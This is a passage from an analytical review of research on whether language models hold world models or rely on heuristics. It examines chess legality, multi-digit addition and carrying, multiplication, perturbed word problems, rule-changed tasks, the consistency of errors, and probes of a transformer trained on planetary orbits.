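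Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rule about check matters much more often on the random boards. The player to move was in check on 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves. A player who knew every rule except the one about check would make almost no illegal moves in the openings but would make one on about half of the random boards.

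Positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check but only 0.9% of the others. Check does not explain all the errors, since GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards even when it was not in check. Some of these errors may come from misreading the FEN, because a language model has to work out which squares an unusual string of letters and digits describes before it can apply any rule.

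*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether language models notice that a position is impossible. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of 500 positions that broke the rules. Many of these positions had obvious faults, such as two white kings or a pawn on the first row. A model could spot such faults by counting pieces or checking one row, so even a high score would be weak evidence that it can work out legal moves.

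Reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4% on random boards and eliminated them after random moves. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens of it brought a smaller relative improvement on unfamiliar boards. That inference is doubtful, because GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens on random boards as in familiar openings. If random boards simply needed more steps, the gain per token would be lower there. The prompt asked for the move before any explanation, so a model without reasoning had to choose in a single pass. GPT-5's improvement suggests that many of its errors without reasoning came from too little computation to apply the rules, not from lacking them.

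## Adding and multiplying longer numbers

In arithmetic, the counterpart of the board or street map is a general procedure. For column addition, the state is the current column and the carry, and the same rule applies in every column, however long the numbers are. Testing a network on longer numbers is supposed to show whether it has learned this procedure or only rules that work for short numbers.

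What a column does to the carry depends only on the sum of its two digits:

- If they sum to 10 or more, the column sends a carry to the left.
- If they sum to 8 or less, it sends none.
- If they sum to 9, it passes on whatever arrives from the right.

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so a 1 is carried to the tens. The tens then add up to 10 (4 + 5 + 1), so a 1 is carried to the hundreds, and the answer begins with 4 instead of 3. People work from right to left, so they already know the carry when they reach a column. Language models usually write the answer from left to right, so the first digit they write may depend on the last column.

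A transformer doesn't need a layer for every column. Like a single column, two neighbouring columns together send a carry, send none or pass one on, so the network could combine columns in pairs, as in the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues analysed. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small transformers that sort digit pairs into these three cases and can solve sums such as 555 + 448, where a carry travels from the last column to the first. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares two-layer networks with a full adder, an electronic circuit that adds two digits and a carry to produce a digit and a new carry. Small networks can therefore learn to carry correctly, but large language models may learn something else from ordinary text.

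### Neurons and circles for short numbers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examines four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, on problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations from a different problem, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. They identified a small set of MLP neurons in the later layers this way. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama's behavior.

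They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Some neurons respond when one number falls in a certain range, others when a number is even or leaves a certain remainder, and others when the result falls in a range such as 150 to 180. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one such pattern. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each slightly raise the score of the correct answer, 158.

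Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems of that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was usually smaller on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the models use the rules. However, missing rules don't seem to explain the models' errors. On average, the problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer less strongly.

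Every number in these problems fit in a single token, which for Llama 3 means no more than 1,000. The models never had to pass a carry from one token to the next, so the study can't show whether the rules extend to longer numbers. The paper notes that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in terms that sound much more like an algorithm. They found that the activations for a number combine a straight line, which represents its size, with positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/10, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. For 7 + 8, seven-tenths of a turn plus eight-tenths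 is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5.

To test this, they replaced the activations for one number with a version rebuilt from only the line and circles. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The models therefore use something close to this representation. But a neuron that responds to a particular remainder could help the model read a position on a circle, so the two studies may describe the same computation at different levels.

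Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers from 0 to 99, where GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. They also found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work even for three-digit numbers.

Anthropic studied the internal computations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. ht0324's review of that work, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes "lookup table" features for addition, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Such a table isn't evidence against a general procedure, because there are only 100 pairs of digits and children memorise the same table before they learn to add in columns. For longer numbers, the question is whether the model can apply the table in every column and carry correctly.

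### Random sums and long carry chains

Suppose a model uses only the two columns to the right of a digit to work out the carry, and treats the carry as zero if the digits in each column sum to 9. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 0.1, and a carry arrives from further right about half the time, so the model gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% of digits wrong. A second model follows the exact procedure but gets a random 0.5% of digits wrong. The table shows how often each model would get the whole sum right.

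| Test | Two-column rule | Exact procedure with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20-digit numbers | 92% | 90% |
| Random 40-digit numbers | 84% | 82% |
| Random 80-digit numbers | 70% | 67% |
| 40-digit numbers with a carry through every column | 0% | 82% |

Long random numbers are a poor test of the carrying procedure because adding them rarely produces long chains of carries. Only about one random 40-digit sum in 6,000 contains a carry that passes through five or more columns in a row. A researcher would need about 1,200 random 40-digit sums to favor one model over the other by ten to one. But if a carry passes through every column, one correct answer is enough to rule out the two-column rule.

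### Short lookahead or a noisy carry

Some language models seem to have a short lookahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on sums of two three-digit numbers. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, a probe could read the tens digit of the answer much more accurately than the units digit, for which its accuracy was below 24%. The models also had particular trouble with the hundreds digit when the tens digits summed to 9, where looking one column ahead is not enough to determine the carry.

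The rest of their numerical evidence is weaker. They calculate that a model that looks one column ahead and guesses when that column sums to 9 would get 97.4% of the hundreds digits right, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally common. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, not 5.3%, so the rule should get only about 95% right. Gemma made roughly half as many errors, which suggests it had some information about the units.

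Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for such partial information. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers, and propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, most errors should occur when Φ is close to a whole number. The errors did cluster there, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well.

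Other tests point to the carry. When Wen and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that represents a larger carry, the model's digit changed accordingly. They also computed digits from the true carry and the column sum that a probe decoded. These digits were right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the model's own, so most of the errors came from the carry rather than the column sum.

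This looks like an imperfect world model, because the network represents and uses the state, but with limited precision. However, a noisy carry behaves much like a rule with short lookahead. Each unit in the sum three columns to the right changes Φ by only 0.001, far less than the noise. If every column in between sums to 9, the model can do little better than guess. Testing sums with long carry chains can therefore rule out random slips, but it doesn't distinguish a short-lookahead rule from a noisy carry.

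Columns that sum to 10 could distinguish a rule that looks one column ahead from a noisy estimate of Φ. In 253 + 151, the tens column produces a carry whether or not the units do, so the rule will always get the hundreds digit right. But Φ is 1.04, so noise of 0.05 would push the estimate below 1 about one time in five, and the carry would be missed.

### Training on short sums and testing on long ones

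Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks a transformer can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones. They used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on token positions. According to their conjecture, length generalisation is likely under three conditions:

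- One transformer, with fixed weights, could solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program solves the task.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails elsewhere.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions, and models trained on counts of at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of up to 150. Ordinary addition has no short program, partly because the model must find the two digits that belong to each column. As predicted, models did no better than chance on sums at least five tokens longer than those in training.

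Zhou and colleagues then put a letter before each digit to mark its column, as in a5 b4 + a3 b7. With these hints, models could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer from left to right or from right to left. But models that wrote from left to right failed completely on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain, while most of those that wrote from right to left were perfect once the training sums exceeded 40 digits. In right-to-left order, the digit just written helps the model work out the carry, so it doesn't have to look ahead.

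The left-to-right models had apparently learned a shortcut that random sums did not expose. Training on a balanced mix of short and long carry chains allowed these models to generalise to longer chains too, so the architecture alone did not cause the failure. More varied training data had also helped with the street maps.

The conjecture predicts which tasks transformers will generalise on, but it doesn't identify the program a network runs. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that later theoretical work has partly resolved the conjecture for one class of tasks. Length generalisation can still be improved on tasks that lack a simple RASP-L program, such as addition. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) does this by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for harder problems.

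### Failures caused by position encoding

A transformer needs position encodings to represent the order of its tokens, and longer inputs can contain positions or distances that were absent from its training data. The GPT-2 chess models had this problem after 150 moves. A network could have a perfect procedure for carrying digits and still fail on longer numbers for the same reason.

Other position encodings have their own problems. Rotary encodings, which many language models use, rotate vectors by an angle that depends on their position. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that longer inputs involve rotations the model never encountered in training, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also notes that rotary encodings may impair length generalisation. ALiBi, another method, reduces attention to distant tokens, which makes it harder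 to bring a carry from the far end of a number.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) designed an encoding called Abacus that gives all digits in the same column the same position. They trained models on numbers of at most 20 digits, written with the units first. On numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus reached 92.9% accuracy, and adding repeated layers and a direct connection from the input to every layer raised this to 99.1%. Models without Abacus did much worse, so trouble lining up the digits was a major cause of their failures.

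Abacus still requires training on every position. During training, the digits of each number were numbered from a random starting position between 1 and 100. With 20 digits, the highest trained position was therefore 119, and the models could add numbers of up to about 120 digits. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) also draws positions at random from a wider range and tests this on addition and six other tasks.

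The high accuracy on 100-digit numbers is weaker evidence of an exact procedure than it seems, because a rule that looked only four columns ahead for carries would get 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right. The models of McLeish and colleagues needed such a rule less, since they wrote the units first, but only testing them on sums with long carry chains would show whether they used one. Chance also affects what a network learns. McLeish and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that differed only in their random seed ranged from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit ones.

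### Multiplication

Multiplication requires more information from distant digits than addition does. In long multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the middle column adds four products of digits and a carry that can be much larger than 1. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a model that failed at this task after ordinary fine-tuning with one that succeeded. The successful model first trained with worked steps, which the researchers gradually removed until it had to give the answer directly. Only the successful model had learned to combine the distant digits needed for each column. Ordinary training can therefore fail to find a solution that the architecture allows.

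The same paper cites evidence that GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication, but some recent models do well without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report that Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right when it was shown ten solved examples and had to answer immediately.

Smaller models' errors seem to follow patterns. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one.

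A model with a coarse state might keep track of whether a digit is odd or even, but not its exact value. A bundle of heuristics would do the same if its rules for remainders were more reliable than its other rules. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Problems without carries were easier, but the noisy-carry formula from addition fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate did.

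### Carries, length and token boundaries in recent models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The systems included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Most made errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Its errors came mainly from not using the code or miscopying the result.

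Many errors came from adding the wrong digits together, as if one number had been shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which put up to three digits in a token, most often shifted a number by three digits. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to use one token per digit, most often shifted it by one. In both cases, the most common shift was one token. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end, so its errors depend on token boundaries as well as length.

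A shifted answer shows that the model can still add the digits it has selected. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a shift only if at least the first six digits matched the shifted sum. This error resembles the Manhattan network's loss of position, but a set of rules for digit pairs would produce the same answer if it received the wrong pairs.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors instead occurred at borderline carries, where it carried from a column totalling 9 or failed to carry from one totalling 10. Shifts and borderline-carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of its errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Bie and colleagues looked at sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For several models, the errors roughly fitted a constant, independent chance of failure at each borderline carry.

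This pattern resembles random slips, but only in places where the carry is easy to misjudge. The classification includes the incoming carry in each total, so it groups digits that sum to 10 with digits that sum to 9 and receive a carry. Separating these cases would be useful because a short-lookahead rule can fail only when the digits sum to 9 and receive a carry, while a noisy carry can fail in both cases.

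### What written steps change

When a model writes out its work, it can read the carry from the text instead of keeping track of it internally. Zhou and colleagues describe this as turning one problem with n sequential steps into n problems with one step each. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication down this way, into steps in which the model multiplies two digits and adds a one-digit carry. There are 100 pairs of digits and nine possible carries, so a model could memorise all 900 cases and still multiply a number of any length by a single digit. At each of these steps, a complete bundle of heuristics gives the same answers as a general procedure.

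Written steps are therefore a weaker test of what the network computes internally, but they make it easier to see where a calculation went wrong. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and correctly wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. That addition needs no carries, so neither a missing multiplication rule nor a lost carry can explain the error.

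A model can also score zero after learning to write out the steps, if it rarely writes them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, only some of which included worked steps. When few problems included them, the models scored close to 0% if they always chose the most probable token. When they instead sampled tokens from their predicted probabilities, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of training examples with worked steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy with the most probable token from about 0% to 100%, even when only a tenth of the training examples had included the steps.

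Language models still make mistakes on longer sums when they write out the steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on written-out addition. They got 97.7% to 99.6% of two-digit sums right but did worse with four and six digits. They scored 96.8% to 100% when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% on sums that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but didn't.

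The first result is expected if the model reads each carry from its own text. But long chains are repetitive, so a model could also succeed by carrying a 1 at every step without checking the digits, though it would then fail on the misleading sums. Long chains are a good test of lookahead when a model answers directly, but when it writes out its steps, they need to be mixed with sums in which the chain breaks off at an unexpected column.

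## Reworded, renamed and rule-changed problems

Word problems and logic puzzles rarely come with an agreed list of states, so researchers can't easily decode a language model's internal state and compare it with the right one. Instead, they change a problem and see how the answers change.

Changing the names in a problem or paraphrasing it should reduce accuracy if a model relies on heuristics tied to particular words, but not if it relies on a world model. New numbers change the answer but not the method. Adding an irrelevant detail changes neither, although the model has to identify the detail as irrelevant.

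Unlike rewording or renaming, changing a rule can make a world model fail too. In a base-9 problem, for example, a perfect adding procedure that always carries at ten would give the base-10 answer, just as heuristics tied to base 10 would. Tests with changed rules therefore measure whether a model can adjust its rules, which the definition of a world model doesn't require.

### Names, numbers and irrelevant details

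In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. The table shows the percent accuracy of four of the models.

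| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names hurt performance less than changing the numbers, which is some evidence against the models relying on rules tied to particular names. Trouble with arithmetic is probably not the main reason that new numbers hurt more. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, and few answers were longer than that.

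Contamination is a more plausible explanation. The original questions are public, so some models may have trained on them, and 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the originals. A model that had memorised some answers would lose points on any new version, however it solved the other questions. Chance may also explain part of the drops, because a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that most drops are statistically significant, but accept that they are not significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

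The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is the type of error to expect from a heuristic, since subtracting would be right in many similar problems.

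The same error could come from misreading the question. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model might interpret the question as excluding small kiwis and then solve that version correctly. Some other questions are also confusing. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both o1 models left out the donated items.

Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. This made little difference to several models, but it is a poor test of whether they reasonably misread the clause as relevant, because a clause that appears only in the final question may look even more important. A better test used eight different questions, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse, which makes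 it less likely that these small models were reasonably misreading the clause.

An imperfect world model could also use irrelevant details. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many of the mistakes made by a network trained on artificial word problems were systematic. They came mainly from internal states that wrongly marked a quantity as necessary or as ready to compute. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the network wrote its first step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also computed unnecessary quantities.

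As relevant clauses were added to the problems, most models' accuracy fell at an increasing rate, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider a sign of pattern matching. However, Raju and Netrapalli's error formula predicts a similar decline for a model that follows the right procedure with some noise. o1-preview's accuracy did not decline.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and used simple comprehension checks to test whether the models understood each change. For addition in base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when it was prompted to think step by step.

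| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
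| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |

Misreading the instructions can't explain most of these drops, although a model can interpret the new rule correctly and still revert to the old one partway through a calculation.

The addition results suggest that GPT-4 relies on both a general procedure and familiarity with particular bases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. If it used only a general procedure with an adjustable base, it should do about as well in base 9 as in base 8. But a single worked example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example can't teach the sums of all 64 pairs of base-8 digits, so GPT-4 must already have been able to do most of what base-8 addition requires. In base 9, however, it needed 16 examples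 to reach 88.4%.

Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer, and they link this to memorisation. GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. A better explanation is that its procedure for adding each column is more reliable in base 10.

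The chess result is harder to reconcile with a model that tracks the board. Swapping the knights and bishops changes the starting position but not how any piece moves. GPT-4 could say where the pieces started, yet it did little better than chance (50%). It may have had a world model that always began from the usual position, or heuristics for familiar openings.

A model that scores low under one changed rule may still adapt to another. When the compass was turned by 90°, Google's PaLM-2 gave the right coordinates 50% of the time when it answered directly and 38% with written steps. When the compass was turned by 180°, PaLM-2 scored 93% and 91%, while GPT-4 scored below 10% with either method.

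In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the rule fixed and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

An exact procedure would decode each letter without regard to the rest of the sentence, so GPT-4 wasn't relying on one alone. But it could have used a noisy procedure and corrected the uncertain output towards likely text, much as people use context to read bad handwriting. This correction helps when the answer is ordinary English but can introduce errors when it isn't. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode the cipher at all.

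### Simple questions for models from 2026

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants.

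The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, they passed an average of 85.8% of families. These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

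The models' errors were concentrated in particular families. Passing a family took 16 correct answers, from four tries at each of four variants, so a model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The models passed far more. But all five succeeded on every family when they needed only one success in several tries, so they didn't lack the ability altogether. Such intermittent errors could come from a world model that sometimes fails on hard inputs or from competing heuristics with nearly equal influence on the answer.

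Most of the errors are also weak evidence about reasoning, because 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% and miscounting objects for 23%. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture starts from the wrong state, so even a perfect procedure would give a wrong answer. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

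Contamination is less of a concern here than with GSM8K. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, and according to Rojas, 432 of the 544 remain private.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats to apply their compression and distinction tests to language models. A typical statement in a puzzle is that one person sits in a certain seat, or two seats away from someone else. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow.

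The compression test gave a model two different lists of statements that allowed exactly the same arrangements. After each list, the model was asked whether up to five further statements were possible. It failed if it accepted a statement after one list but rejected it after the other.

| Model | Complete puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
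| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but treated equivalent lists alike only 21% of the time. Qwen scored highest of the eight models on this compression test, at 53%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a complete puzzle leaves only one arrangement and the compression test often leaves several. In the compression test, the model has to judge what is possible rather than what is true. Suppose the statements establish only that Ann is in seat 1. "Bob is in seat 2" is then possible but doesn't follow, and a model that confused what is possible with what follows would make errors even if it represented the right arrangements.

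Random errors could also explain the score, but only if they were common. If GPT-4 made independent errors in 16% of its judgments, it would give matching answers to all five pairs of questions about 21% of the time. Asking GPT-4 the same questions twice after the same list would show how much of the disagreement came from chance and how much from the different statements.

### Mistakes that recur across questions

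The repeated-error test also works for facts. Suppose a model answers two types of question about the same 100 cities, one asking which of two cities is further west and the other asking for a city's longitude. It makes ten mistakes on each type. If the model uses one internal map for both, the mistakes should mostly involve the same ten cities. If it uses separate heuristics, only about one city should appear in both sets of mistakes by chance. Accuracy is 90% in either case, so only the overlap distinguishes the two accounts.

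Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for this kind of consistency in GPT-4o. The model made the same mistakes across different phrasings of a prompt, and even across languages. But its mistakes often differed between substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

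Consistency across languages is evidence against rules tied to particular words, since translation replaces nearly all the words. It is weaker evidence against heuristics in general, because a heuristic could respond to internal features that several languages share. The inconsistency across prompts could come from separate heuristics for different types of question, several local world models, or a single map with unreliable readouts. In the example with cities, a model might have the right longitudes and still compare them incorrectly.

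Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, turn the idea of consistency into a measurement. They divide the variation in a model's responses into three parts: variation due to what the user wants, variation due to how the user words it, and instability when the prompt stays the same. If Y is the response, p the purpose and w the wording, the law of total variance gives

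Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | p]) + E[Var(E[Y | p, w] | p)] + E[Var(Y | p, w)].

The three terms correspond to purpose, wording and instability, in that order. If a model has a good world model, purpose should account for most of the variation in its responses. Kunievsky and Evans found that purpose generally accounted for a larger share in larger models, but the advantage was often modest and didn't hold in every domain.

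The share of variance due to purpose also depends on which purposes the researcher compares. If purpose contributes 8 units of variance and wording and instability contribute 1 each, the share is 80%. If the purposes are more similar and contribute only 2 units, the share falls to 50%, even though the model is no more sensitive to wording. A model whose answers are consistently wrong can also score as high as one that is consistently correct.

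The GSM-Symbolic results allow a rough version of this calculation for right and wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points between sets of 100 questions. If each set was an independent draw, differences between versions of the same question contributed 0.089 (100 × 0.0299²) of the total variance of 0.165 (0.791 × 0.209), or about 54%. The rest came from some questions being harder in every version. Instability contributed nothing, because the model always chose its most probable token. More than half of the variation therefore depended on the names and numbers in problems that required the same steps. Certain numbers make a problem harder, so wording does not account for all of this variation.

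### How consistent people are

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a student who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed. That may be true of simple sums, but people's answers to other kinds of questions do change with the wording and the order of the options. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to paraphrased survey questions about 85% of the time. One of the nine AI systems tested did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. On another question, reversing the order of the answer options lowered the share of people choosing a particular answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by close to zero for three models but by about 10.6 points for a Mistral model. These survey questions had no right answers, so the results are only a loose guide to how people handle word problems.

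People's reasoning also varies when the question stays the same. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested 70 people on everyday reasoning problems they had got wrong, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right. Their two answers were moderately consistent, though consistency varied with the type of problem. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people took a reasoning test twice. The estimated distance between two sets of answers was 11.5 for different people and 9.0 for the same person. People therefore have stable patterns of reasoning, but their answers still vary a great deal from one test to the next.

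Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to rules like base-9 addition if they had enough time, even if they made more mistakes under pressure. By the same reasoning, an inconsistent model may have a world model that it uses unreliably. Repeating each question several times would help test this. If GPT-4o contradicts itself as often on identical prompts as on very different prompts about the same fact, random sampling could explain the inconsistency. If it answers each prompt consistently but its answers conflict across prompts, the cause must be how it stores or uses the information.

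## Learning new tasks about the same world

The tests so far gave models unfamiliar inputs but required a familiar kind of output, such as the next move or turn. A network with a world model should also learn to answer new questions about familiar inputs more easily, because many questions about an Othello game depend only on the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, describes a test in which the researchers fine-tune a trained network (continue its training on a small new dataset) and then check how it extends the new task to other inputs. In a thread about the paper, Vafa (2025) compares this to astronomy, where Kepler could already predict orbits but Newton's laws also explained pendulums and cannonballs.

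### Respecting and distinguishing states

Suppose histories 1 and 2 lead to board A, and histories 3 and 4 lead to board B. A researcher gives each board a random label, 0 or 1. The researcher then fine-tunes the network on some labelled histories and records its predictions for these four. The researcher repeats this many times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels.

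Vafa, Chang and colleagues calculate two scores from the predictions:

- **Respecting state** measures how often the network gives the same label to two histories that lead to the same board.
- **Distinguishing state** measures how often it gives different labels to two histories that lead to different boards.

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, as three simple cases show.

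| How the network labels the four histories | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| By board | 1 | 1 |
| Same label for all four | 1 | 0 |
| Separate random guess for each | 0 | 1 |

They call the test an inductive bias probe, because it shows which patterns a network tends to learn when the data fit several. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it does not read the network's activations.

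### Planets and forces

The paper's main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

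They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which has magnitude F = Gm₁m₂/r². They supplied the force at 1% of the points for the eight planets of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and used a search program to find a formula for its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The program found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of an "oracle" that received the true state and copied the answers for the most similar states.

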